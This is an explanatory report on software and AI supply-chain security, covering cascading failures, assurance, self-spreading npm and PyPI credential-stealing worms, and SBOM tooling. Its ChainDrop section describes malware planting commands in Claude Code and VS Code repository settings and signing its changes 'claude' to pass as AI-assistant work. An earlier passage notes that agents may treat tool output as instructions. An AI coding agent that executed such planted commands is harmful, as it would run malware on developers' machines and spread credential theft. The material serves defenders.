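# Supply-chain security assurance for software and AI: dependencies and cascading cyber incidents

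## What a software and AI supply chain is, and what assurance must show

A software supply chain consists of the people who write a program's code, the components they take from others, the tools that turn the code into a finished product, and the channels that deliver the product and its updates to users. Hardly any organization makes all of this itself. A hospital, for example, buys programs that their sellers built largely from free components maintained by strangers, and much of that software runs on computers rented from a cloud company. This saves money and time, but it also means that one mistake or break-in at a component maker can affect thousands of organizations that have never heard of that maker. Supply-chain security is the work of preventing or limiting such harm, and supply-chain assurance is the narrower work of showing, with evidence, how far that has succeeded.

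The basic unit is the dependency, a component or service that a system needs and that someone else makes or runs. Dependencies have dependencies of their own. These are called transitive dependencies, however deep they are, and the user usually did not choose them. Upstream means toward a component's maker, and downstream means toward its users. An artifact is any file that one party makes and passes on, such as a package, dataset or model. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, defines an artifact's supply chain recursively, as its own source code and build steps plus the supply chains of all its dependencies.

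### One application, from source code to running system

A small company might make a web application that patients use to book hospital appointments. The hospital pays the company for it, so on paper the hospital has one supplier.

The company's programmers write source code and store it in a repository, usually on a platform that another firm runs. The hospital already has to trust both the programmers and the platform. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* pairs each link of the chain with a real incident, including a failure of each of these two. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, slipped in a change that redirected funds to the contractor. An attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes.

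The next part of the chain is the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release. The pipeline downloads the dependencies, combines them with the company's own code, runs tests and packages the result. Most dependencies come from a registry, a public store from which package tools download components; npm serves JavaScript and PyPI serves Python. A careful company keeps a lockfile, which fixes the exact version and hash of every dependency (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). The list of trusted parties now includes whoever runs the pipeline, whoever runs the registry, and the maintainers of every direct and transitive dependency, each with their own repository and pipeline. An attacker who controls the pipeline can tamper with a release without touching the source code, as happened at the software maker SolarWinds in an attack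 discovered in 2020.

The company then publishes the release. Anyone who holds its publishing credential, a secret or short-lived token used to release new versions, can publish in its name. Some registries now offer trusted publishing, in which a named build pipeline receives a short-lived token, so nobody has to store a secret. At Codecov, a maker of code-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location users downloaded from. The route from publisher to user has weak points too. SLSA cites a researcher who ran mirrors (copies) of several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them. It also cites an attacker who gave a malicious package a name similar to Browserify, a JavaScript tool, and waited for people to choose it by mistake.

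Finally, the application runs on rented servers, calls outside services for log-in or text messages, and receives updates for as long as anyone uses it. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the success of supply-chain attacks to users' implicit trust in legitimate channels such as updates. The first defense it calls for is removing that trust. This is hard for the hospital because it has no contract with most of the parties it trusts and could not name them.

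### What an AI application adds

If the company adds an AI assistant that answers patients' questions and can move appointments, everything above still applies, because an AI application is also a program with many ordinary dependencies. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. The package stole data from the machines of people who installed it. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford research center, counts this among the notable attacks on AI supply chains, although the attack didn't require an AI model.

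The new dependencies start with training data, the examples from which a model learns. Outside contractors often collect and label these examples. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Few application companies train a large model from scratch. Many download finished weights from a model hub, a site that distributes models and datasets. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary published by the British defense institute RUSI. Other companies never hold the weights and instead send each question over the network to a hosted model service, which returns an answer. They can see little of the training data, the infrastructure or the provider's changes.

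An assistant that can move appointments is an agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Here the tools are a calendar, the patient database and perhaps a third-party plug-in. Each tool is a dependency, and so is any text it returns, because the model may treat that text as an instruction. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance that agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, groups such dependencies into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

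SLSA starts the chain at source code, which people wrote or at least reviewed. A model's weights are instead the output of a training process, and a reviewer cannot read through them for a suspicious passage as one can with code. A buyer who wants to know what a model will do therefore has to rely on records of how its maker trained it and on tests of how it behaves, and with a hosted service the buyer may not be able to see even the records. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of the 18 participants said that their organization had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. With so few participants the figure is only an indication, but visibility is probably not much better in other organizations.

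### Three ways in which a dependency does harm

Security specialists usually sort harm by the property it threatens. Integrity means nobody has altered a system or its data without authority. Confidentiality means only those entitled to information can read it. Availability means the system works when its users need it. A dependency can damage any of these properties, and there are three different ways it does so.

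An attacker may take over a maintainer's account, a repository or a pipeline and add harmful code to a component, or publish a component that is harmful from the start. Integrity is lost first. Depending on the attacker's aim, other losses may follow, such as confidentiality if records are stolen or availability if disks are wiped. Checks for tampering would not have caught SpySheriff, a malicious program whose makers sold it as protection against spyware, because nobody altered it on the way to the user.

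A software component may contain an accidental flaw that attackers later exploit. Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known case in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In November 2021 Chinese researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a small utility inside millions or perhaps billions of devices and systems. The flaw was in genuine copies of Log4j, as its maintainers had released them, and it let an attacker take total control of a vulnerable machine. Such control puts confidentiality, integrity and availability all at risk, although the usual concern with such a flaw is that intruders will steal data. The volunteers who maintain Log4j took two weeks to release a repair, by which time attacks had begun, and then had to release a second and a third. Many organizations struggled to apply the repairs because Log4j lay beneath many layers of other packages.

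A component may also stop working, which threatens availability. Forscey and colleagues describe how, in October 2021, one mistaken command during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centers after a bug in an auditing system let the command through. Billions of users lost Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for six hours. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world, also involved no attacker. A component can also be withdrawn, as when the maker of mimemagic, a small package, removed it from its registry without warning. Attacks can cause a loss of availability too, and Chandramouli and colleagues list making an upstream dependency unavailable among their possible effects.

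The distinction matters because a defense against one kind of harm may not help against another, or may even make it worse. Proof that an update is authentic does not protect against an honest mistake in it. Waiting a few weeks before installing new releases gives others time to discover malicious ones, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for those weeks.

### Two routes of a cascade

A cascade is harm that passes from the first victim to others through dependencies. Forscey and colleagues describe two forms. In a chain reaction, the harm travels step by step, as when attackers take down an internet exchange point, the firms that relied on it can no longer serve their customers, and those customers stop serving theirs. In contagion, the harm strikes many organizations at once through a part they share. Log4j, for example, exposed a hospital and a shipping company in the same week because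 both ran the same code, although they had no dealings with each other. The two forms can combine, as when a flaw in common software hits several hosting companies and each takes its customers down.

The terms for these failures are not settled. In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) call failures that spread step by step "cascading" and those with a shared cause "common-cause". They also list escalating failures, in which one disruption makes an unrelated one worse or slower to repair. In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) also use the cascading and common-cause categories, and add independent failures.

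Deloitte (2022) also distinguishes between organizations that use the same hardware or software and organizations that use the same running service. When organizations use the same hardware or software, each has its own copy, so attackers must reach every copy and each owner can repair its own. A shared service has a single installation, so if it fails, all its users lose it at once and can do little except wait for the provider. Some incidents fit more than one category. The 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, blocked access to Twitter, PayPal and other sites. Columbia SIPA (2020) presents it as the model case of a domino effect, but under Deloitte's scheme it looks as much like the failure of a shared service.

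Stergiopoulos and colleagues report that failures in infrastructure such as power and telecommunications spread from one operator to another more often than people had expected, but rarely affect anyone four or five steps away. In their example, a burst pipe flooded a telephone exchange in Rome in 2004, disrupting airport check-in, post offices, banks and the power company's remote monitoring, all of which depended directly on the exchange. This suggests that concentration, the reliance of many organizations on the same few suppliers, is a bigger worry than the length of the chain. The finding may not carry over to software, because it rests on failures reported in the media, most of which began in energy or communications. A power cut may weaken as it spreads because operators have generators and reserves, but malware that copies itself is as strong at the fifth victim as at the first.

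### What assurance means

Assurance has a stricter meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2025), the final draft of an ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. NIST has adopted nearly the same wording and adds that the grounds come from methods that generate credible evidence, such as tests and audits.

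Assurance depends on the claim being made, which the draft standard defines as a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with stated limits, conditions and a period for which it applies. "Our booking application is secure" does not meet this definition. "Every file in this release came from the reviewed source code through our own pipeline" comes much closer, because evidence could show it to be false. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security assurance framework* (2012) states that nobody can reasonably claim a complex system is completely secure, and that the only safe prediction is that it will eventually fail.

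A security control is a safeguard, such as a password check or a rule that two people review every change. Assurance adds no safeguard. It comes from the work that shows that a control's makers built it properly. ISO/IEC gives the example of two-factor login, which people often credit with more assurance than a password. It is a stronger mechanism, but that strength alone does not provide more assurance.

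A certificate is a third party's attestation that a product, process, system or person meets set requirements. It can serve as evidence, and may be the best evidence available to a buyer with no laboratory. Its value depends on what the assessor examined and when. A certificate for the booking company's management procedures is weak evidence about the release the company shipped last night, and weaker evidence about the components in that release.

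A supplier's promise is weaker evidence still. A contract clause stating that the software contains no malicious code may give the hospital someone to sue, but it gives no reason to believe the statement. RUSI's commentary similarly complains that buyers in AI supply chains in general assume trust that nobody has demonstrated.

Even good assurance shows only that a system meets its stated objectives, which may be the wrong ones. ISO/IEC concede that a product with low assurance and well-chosen objectives can be safer than one with high assurance and poor objectives. For example, a flawless record that a package came from its maker's pipeline is strong evidence of its origin, but a vulnerable copy of Log4j could have had such a record.

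For a given dependency, the methods of assurance answer four questions:

- What is inside? Inventories answer this. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an AI BOM extends the list to models, datasets and training steps. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that an SBOM alone cannot manage vulnerabilities, since it only tells the user which components to look at.
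- Where did it come from? Signatures help here, and so do provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and which build process produced an artifact.
- Is it sound? Vetting of components and tests of models and data bear on this. So does a cooldown, a rule that a new release must have been public for a set time before anyone installs it, which lets evidence against a bad release come in.
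- What happens if it fails? Here the evidence comes from exercises, recovery tests and studies of who depends on whom. A perfect inventory of authentic, well-tested parts leaves this question open.

The hospital needs to know that patients can book appointments and that their records stay private. No single answer supports that broader claim, so someone has to combine the answers in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Under the draft standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they should demand. By that rule, the hospital should ask far more about its patient database than about the component that draws the calendar, unless that component can also read the database.

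## How one stolen credential spreads malware from package to package

The booking company's build pipeline has to install the component that draws the calendar, even if that component cannot read the patient database. The pipeline may hold the credential the company uses to publish its packages. A malicious component that runs there can copy the credential and use it to publish infected versions of those packages. Since September 2025, several worms (malware that copies itself from victim to victim) have automated this.

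### The loop and the condition for growth

An attacker first gains control of one publisher's account or token and releases a malicious version of a package. Developers and build pipelines install it, often as a transitive dependency they did not choose directly. The malware then searches the machine for secrets in the files where programming tools store them, and sometimes in the memory of the running pipeline. If it finds a publishing credential, it looks up the packages that the credential's owner can release, adds itself to each one and publishes new versions. Anyone who installs those versions may be the next victim. Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker doesn't have to do anything by hand after the first break-in.

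Whether such a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new publishers each compromised publisher leads to, on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. If R is above one, each round of victims tends to be larger than the last. If it is below one, the rounds shrink, and a single first victim leads on average to 1/(1 − R) compromised publishers in all, counting itself. As a rough model,

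R = n × p × q

where n is the number of machines that install a publisher's poisoned releases before the registry removes them, p is the share of those machines on which the malicious code runs, and q is the average number of new publishers whose usable credentials it finds on such a machine.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 machines install the releases, the code runs on 80% of them, and one in 400 of those holds a usable credential of a new publisher. Then R is 2, and the worm reaches about a thousand publishers in the tenth round after the first victim. If the code runs on only 20% of the machines, R is 0.5 and the outbreak ends after about two publishers. So a defense doesn't have to be perfect to stop a worm. But R is an average, and actual spread varies widely around it because most machines yield no new publisher, while a few belong to people who maintain very popular packages.

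A stolen credential must also have the right permissions to spread malware. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that ChainDrop, the worm of August 2026, starts its publishing code only if it finds an npm token that can write packages and skip two-factor authentication. Such tokens exist so that a pipeline can publish without a person present to give the second proof of identity that is normally required.

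### Shai-Hulud, the precursor

Shai-Hulud, the first worm to spread this way across npm on a large scale, appeared in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that it affected 195 packages, with over 500 malicious versions published from dozens of maintainers' accounts.

A second version followed in November and reached 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the monitoring company Datadog, this version spread without a central command server, so defenders had no single machine to shut down. It also contained code to erase the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, but there is no evidence that this code ran on every infected machine.

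### From a security scanner to LiteLLM and Telnyx

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to move between companies and registries within days. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reconstructs the order of events.

The attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically through ready-made steps for GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. On March 19 the attackers, who already held compromised credentials, released a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one ready-made step, and all seven of another, to malicious code. Pipelines that used these labels then ran the attackers' code, even though their owners had changed nothing. The code copied the running pipeline's memory, which holds the secrets the job uses, and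 searched the usual places for stored credentials. This gave the attackers other organizations' publishing tokens and cloud keys.

A scanner is a valuable target because many organizations run it on every change and it needs to read nearly everything. Projects often run it in the same job that builds and publishes a release, which gives it access to the publishing token even though scanning doesn't require it.

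By March 20 the attackers were using stolen npm tokens. Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, reported a new worm less than 24 hours after the Trivy attack. It was in 47 packages, 44 of them from two publishers. Datadog's later list of affected packages includes other publishers, such as the health-care company Virta Health. By March 22 the attackers were also using the same infrastructure to serve a script that erased server clusters with Iranian time-zone or language settings and installed a back door on others. That day they also renamed 44 repositories in Aqua's internal GitHub organization.

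On March 23 the attackers compromised two ready-made pipeline steps and two code editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company. One of the pipeline steps runs Checkmarx's scanner, KICS. The malware again collected the credentials of whatever pipeline it ran in. Datadog links this attack to the earlier ones because they share a method, but it does not identify the credential that let the attackers in.

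On March 24, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. Programs use this Python package to send requests to models from many AI providers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the releases to a publishing token exposed by the compromised Trivy. The malware stole cloud keys, database passwords and pipeline secrets. If it found a suitable credential for a server cluster, it could spread through the whole cluster. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them.

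Three days later the attackers released two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. These also collected credentials and encrypted them with the same key as the LiteLLM malware. PyPI traces the compromise of both packages to the exposure through the Trivy scanner, so the attack spread at least partly from Trivy to each package, and not only from one victim to the next as the dates suggest. Cleaning up LiteLLM would therefore not have protected Telnyx, whereas replacing every credential that a compromised Trivy could have read might have protected both.

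According to Trent, TeamPCP later reached more victims with a worm that spread in April and May. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts over 170 npm packages in the worm's largest wave, on May 11, including 65 from the automation company UiPath. Trent also reports that the group then published the worm's source code, which makes later worms of the same family harder to attribute.

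### ChainDrop

On August 4, 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a small package for storing data, and several related ones. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives the sequence in UTC:

- 09:02: The attacker adds malicious files to keyv's repository.
- 09:35: The project's own pipeline publishes the result as keyv 6.0.0.
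- 09:38: The first infected package from an unrelated publisher appears.
- 10:09 to 10:14: Nine more of the maintainer's packages go out in infected versions.
- 10:17: Someone posts the first public warning.
- 10:28: The last of the maintainer's 11 infected packages goes out.
- 10:39: npm starts removing infected versions.
- About 11:15: The default version of keyv goes back to 5.6.0.
- 13:20: The count stands at 444 packages and 2,212 versions, less than four hours after the first release.

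The attacker released malicious versions of the first 11 packages without an npm token, because control of the GitHub account was enough to trigger the projects' normal release process. That process used trusted publishing and attached valid provenance attestations. The worm then republished the other 433 packages using credentials it had found on victims' machines.

Those 433 packages came from far fewer publishers. Likhith lists 141 in the namespace (a group of one owner's packages) of the software company ServiceTitan alone, and the three largest namespaces hold about two thirds of the total. A single stolen token that can publish all of a company's packages makes an outbreak look enormous even if R is modest. The timeline shows when each publisher's packages appeared but not which installation exposed that publisher's credentials, so nobody can calculate R from it.

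Other trackers published different totals. Integrity360 (2026) gave 452 packages and 2,251 versions, which a slightly later cutoff would explain. CPO Magazine (2026) reported that the security firm Aikido counted 868 packages but only 1,380 versions. A later cutoff should raise both numbers, so the firms must have counted differently, perhaps in how they treated old versions that the worm republished. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the total at over 1,300 package versions. A day later, the Australian computer emergency team AUSCERT reported more than 1,300 packages in its *Week in review* (2026), probably the same figure with the wrong unit.

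Download totals are even less informative about the damage. The Singapore agency's figure of 2 billion a month covers normal downloads of all versions of the affected packages, including clean ones. The malicious version of keyv was the default for about 100 minutes. At keyv's usual rate of some 154 million downloads a week, all its versions together would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in that period, and projects with a lockfile would have kept receiving an older version. Pipelines also download the same package repeatedly, so even a count of malicious downloads would overstate the number of infected machines.

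StepSecurity searched about 44,000 runs of public build pipelines that it monitors for connections to the attackers' server, and found 15. Five were its own experiments. The other ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source portal for software developers. Backstage had a lockfile, but it didn't apply because these runs were tests that create a new application and install the newest version of everything. The tests had no access to the project's stored secrets, only to a temporary token that GitHub cancels when a job ends. Likhith found no evidence of stolen credentials, and the malware apparently didn't spread from there. The search did not cover private pipelines or developers' own computers, where the worm probably found most of its credentials.

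ChainDrop also spread by planting commands in the repositories it could reach, in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. A developer who opened such a repository in VS Code, or started a Claude Code session there, could run the malware without installing any package. Elastic found that with the right kind of GitHub token the worm could do this in up to 50 branches (parallel versions of the code) of each repository. It signed these changes with the name "claude", so they looked like the routine work of an AI assistant. Removing the infected package doesn't remove the planted commands. The worm also leaves behind a monitor that runs further attack code when a stolen GitHub token stops working, so Likhith advises removing the monitor before revoking the stolen tokens.

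### Worms that start when the software is used

The Shai-Hulud family depended mainly on installation scripts, small programs that a package can run while npm is installing it. On September 23, 2026, a worm called sckit appeared in two packages, one on npm and one on PyPI, from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time"), reports that neither package ran anything malicious during installation. The npm package was a plugin for agent software and started the worm when a user launched that software. The PyPI package started the worm when a program loaded the package. Blocking installation scripts therefore had no effect, and a check that looked only at those scripts could have missed the worm.

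The earlier LiteLLM and Telnyx malware also ran after installation rather than during it. Datadog examined the files and found that one LiteLLM version ran when a program loaded the affected part of the package, the other ran whenever Python started, and both Telnyx versions ran when a program loaded them. PyPI's report instead describes the malware as running on installation. sckit added code to publish itself on both the JavaScript and Python registries, so a token stolen from a JavaScript developer's machine could lead to infected Python packages, or the reverse. Investigators found no infected packages beyond MemTensor's two, so sckit's ability to spread between registries has not been shown in practice.

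Some worms never reach the publishers of widely used packages. GitGuardian (2026) describes IronWorm, which infected 36 npm packages in early June before defenders stopped it short of any widely used one. On October 8, an infected version of Tensorlake's npm package went out through the project's own release process. Tensorlake provides isolated environments for AI agents. Trent reports that this worm skipped most build pipelines and targeted developers' computers instead. Researchers flagged the infected version within minutes, and npm removed it. The package had only about 12,000 downloads a week, which also limited the damage.

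### What would break the loop

Switching off installation scripts lowers p, the share of machines on which the malware runs. npm 12, which GitHub, npm's owner, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user has approved them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) also lists a block on dependencies from outside the registry. Socket, a security company, observed that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at installation. Robert (2026) notes that pnpm, a rival package tool, restricted installation scripts in January 2025, well before npm did. ChainDrop struck four weeks after the release of npm 12 and still spread through installation scripts, presumably because many machines had older versions. The protection will grow as people upgrade, but attackers can get around it, as the makers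 of sckit did, by having the malware run when someone uses the package.

Short-lived credentials lower q, the supply of credentials worth stealing. An ordinary PyPI token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can wait weeks to use it. Trusted publishing, which PyPI and npm both offer, uses short-lived tokens that leave a thief very little time. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the attacks. Security then depends on who controls the pipeline, as the first 11 ChainDrop packages showed, and malware inside a pipeline can still steal a short-lived token if it acts at once. The link between package and pipeline can also fail. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that some npm packages trusted repositories whose names an outsider could claim. GitHub now cancels such a link if nobody validates it within 48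 hours.

Separate publishing jobs also lower q. If the scanner and the tests run in one job and only a second job can publish, malware in the first job finds no publishing credential. The Backstage tests, for example, had nothing of lasting value to steal. Separation works only if the first job cannot alter what the second one uses. Attackers have got around it by tampering with the cache, the store of reusable files that pipeline jobs share. GitHub (2026) lists a change from June that stops less trusted jobs from writing to the cache.

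Human approval can block a malicious release even after a credential has leaked. Under staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A worm that has only a publishing token can add versions to the queue but cannot release them. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. In six, the attacker had only a publishing token, and in the other six, the attacker had taken over the maintainer's registry account. Staging should stop token-only attacks. It is weaker against account takeovers, where much depends on whether the attacker can also pass the two-factor check.

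Staging would probably have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, because the attacker had taken over a GitHub account and maintainers approve staged releases on npm. PyPI recommends a similar review before publication, but approval comes from a GitHub account, so it would have been a weaker barrier to that attacker. Either review also depends on the maintainer checking the release before approving it. The infected keyv differed from the previous test version only in two added files and a few lines of settings, which are easy to miss in a list of changes, although an unexpected approval request should be a warning.

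The registries have also tried to catch infected packages sooner, which lowers n. PyPI can now quarantine a package automatically when reporters with a good record flag it, as happened with Telnyx. npm scans new versions for malware before making them available, but *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented got past the scan in four releases.

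Much of this is still optional on npm. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends allowing pipelines only to stage releases, but maintainers can still let them publish directly. For projects that cannot yet use trusted publishing, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces a token that can stage a version but not release it. A thief could still use this token to make an old, vulnerable version the one users receive by default. The tokens that ChainDrop looked for can still publish without two-factor authentication, though GitHub plans to end direct publishing with them around January 2027.

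## Listing dependencies and finding the critical ones

When an infected release or a serious flaw becomes public, an organization first has to find out whether it has the affected component. In December 2021, many organizations could not tell whether they had Log4j, a component that Java programs use to record their activity in logs. A flaw known as Log4Shell made vulnerable versions treat certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch and run code from another machine. An attacker only had to get such text into a log, for instance by typing it into a log-in form.

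### The search for Log4j

*Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (Wetter and Ringland, 2021) reports that more than 35,000 packages in Maven Central, the main registry for Java, depended on Log4j. That was over 8% of the registry. About 17,000 of these packages used log4j-core, the part that contained the flaw. In more than 80% of cases Log4j was an indirect dependency, often five levels down and sometimes nine, so a team that checked only its direct dependencies would probably have missed it. The depth also slowed repairs, because maintainers often had to wait for the next package down the chain to release a fixed version. Java products often pack their libraries inside other files, sometimes under new names, so a search for files called "log4j" did not find every copy.

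The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a panel of US officials and security executives, reported in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* that one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 16 people, protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw. The board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

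That forecast has been accurate so far. In late 2023, the security company Veracode found Log4j versions vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2.8% of about 38,000 applications. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported that around 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of vulnerable versions. Some builds were therefore still requesting those versions four years after the fix, though the download figure doesn't measure the share of running systems that are vulnerable.

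### What goes into an SBOM

An SBOM should turn such a search into a lookup. Its author can produce it at three stages:

- Before the build, a tool reads the source code's manifest, in which programmers name the dependencies they chose, or the lockfile, which also covers the transitive ones.
- During the build, a tool records what the pipeline puts into the product.
- After the build, a tool examines the finished binary and tries to recognize the components in it.

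A list made from source code may include test tools that customers never receive, and it misses anything the build adds later. Binary analysis examines the file the customer gets, and a buyer can do it without the source code. But the tool has to recognize each component from traces in the file, so it may miss an altered copy.

The current official baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July with 17 partner agencies. It creates no new legal duties, but the EU will require SBOMs under a separate law from December 2027. It lists 17 data fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's signature, the tool that made it and the stage at which the tool ran. The other eight describe each component. For a vulnerable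 copy of Log4j, an entry would give the name (log4j-core), the version (2.14.1), the producer (the Apache Software Foundation), the license, a hash, the hash algorithm, one or more standard identifiers, and the component that includes log4j-core.

The two dominant file formats are SPDX, which comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to track licenses, and CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The choice of format has little effect on the contents. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) found that two popular generators produced the same information in either format.

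For a case like Log4Shell, the most important change is that the 2026 version asks for every component, including transitive dependencies at any depth. The 2021 version asked only for top-level dependencies, which would have left Log4j off most lists. CISA explains that when a new flaw becomes public, recipients should be able to conclude that it does not affect them if the flawed component is not on their list. This standard is demanding because a single missing entry can make that conclusion false.

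### From a list to a warning

A scanner finds known flaws by looking up each entry in vulnerability databases and checking whether its version falls within the affected range. For example, log4j-core 2.14.1 matches the Log4Shell record, but version 2.17.1 does not. The lookup depends on identifiers such as the CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), which the US National Vulnerability Database uses to name products, and the PURL (package URL), which combines a package's type, name and version.

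A match can fail even when the component is on the list. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that installs a package called @hot-loader/react-dom under the alias react-dom. Two of the three tools tested listed the alias and the third listed the real name, so a scanner could check the records of the wrong package. For another dependency, which came from GitHub rather than the registry, one tool gave a version number, another a web address and the third a code that identifies a change to the source.

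False alarms are also common. Zhou and colleagues gave accurate SBOMs to two scanners and checked the results by hand for 16 projects. They could confirm only nine of 113 warnings. In most of the other cases, the project contained an affected version but never called the vulnerable code. An analysis of which functions each program calls removed about 62% of the false alarms. The sample was small, and the study chose most of the projects because they had a typical number of warnings, so the rate may differ in large commercial products. Checking whether a program calls the vulnerable code is also hard to automate, because vulnerability records often do not name the function that contains the flaw.

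A supplier can use a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to declare whether a given flaw affects a given product, whether it has fixed the flaw, or whether it is still investigating. For example, a company whose product contained only the harmless part of Log4j could have declared it "not affected" by Log4Shell, which would have saved each customer from investigating. But VEX is only a format. Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in it verifies the supplier's claim, and that the work of analysis moves from the customer to the supplier. A customer who accepts a wrong "not affected" may leave a vulnerability unfixed.

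### How far the tools disagree

Prado and colleagues tested three free generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. The generators were Syft, cdxgen and Trivy, the scanner that TeamPCP compromised in March 2026. The researchers created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured the share of its packages that each tool listed.

| Tool | JavaScript, with lockfile | Rust, with lockfile | Without a lockfile |
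|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if installation succeeds; 3.2% for Rust |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty list |

The low figures for JavaScript arise mainly because tools differ in whether they list the many packages needed only during development, for example to run tests. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed in production and none of the 4,930 needed only for development, but it listed both kinds in projects that used two other JavaScript package tools. Trivy leaves out development packages by default, but a programming error causes it to list some of their dependencies as if the application used them directly. Prado and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the standards, which specify how to describe a dependency but not which dependencies to include.

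What a dependency list should cover depends on what an organization needs to find out. After Log4Shell, organizations needed to know what was running in their products, but after ChainDrop they needed to know what had run on developers' machines and in build pipelines, where a development package can steal a credential as easily as any other package. Prado and colleagues therefore recommend separate SBOMs for development and deployment.

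The empty lists are more worrying, because a reader may take one to mean that a project has no dependencies. Lockfiles were also missing from the main folders of 1,673 of the 2,414 open-source projects in the dataset that Zhou and colleagues used. They tried to create the missing lockfiles automatically and succeeded for 96% of the Rust projects but only 19% of the Python projects. A lockfile created this way records the versions that a package tool would install today, which may differ from those in a product that shipped last year.

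Tools can list dependencies very accurately when a project has a lockfile. Zhou and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy produced identical and complete lists for every Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP project they tested. The team left out JavaScript because both tools returned empty lists for npm's lockfile. Their perfect score for Trivy on Rust conflicts with the 84% in the later study, perhaps because the two teams used different versions, projects and rules of comparison. Both teams treated the lockfile as the correct list, so neither could measure how often a tool misses code that a programmer copied by hand or that a program loads only while running. Of the three tools, cdxgen looks for copied libraries by file name, but it sometimes lists packages that don't exist.

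Older research found similar problems. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) describes tools that ignored lockfiles, left out dependencies that had no pinned version, or guessed the version. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports that attackers may be able to manipulate an SBOM by exploiting how some tools read package files.

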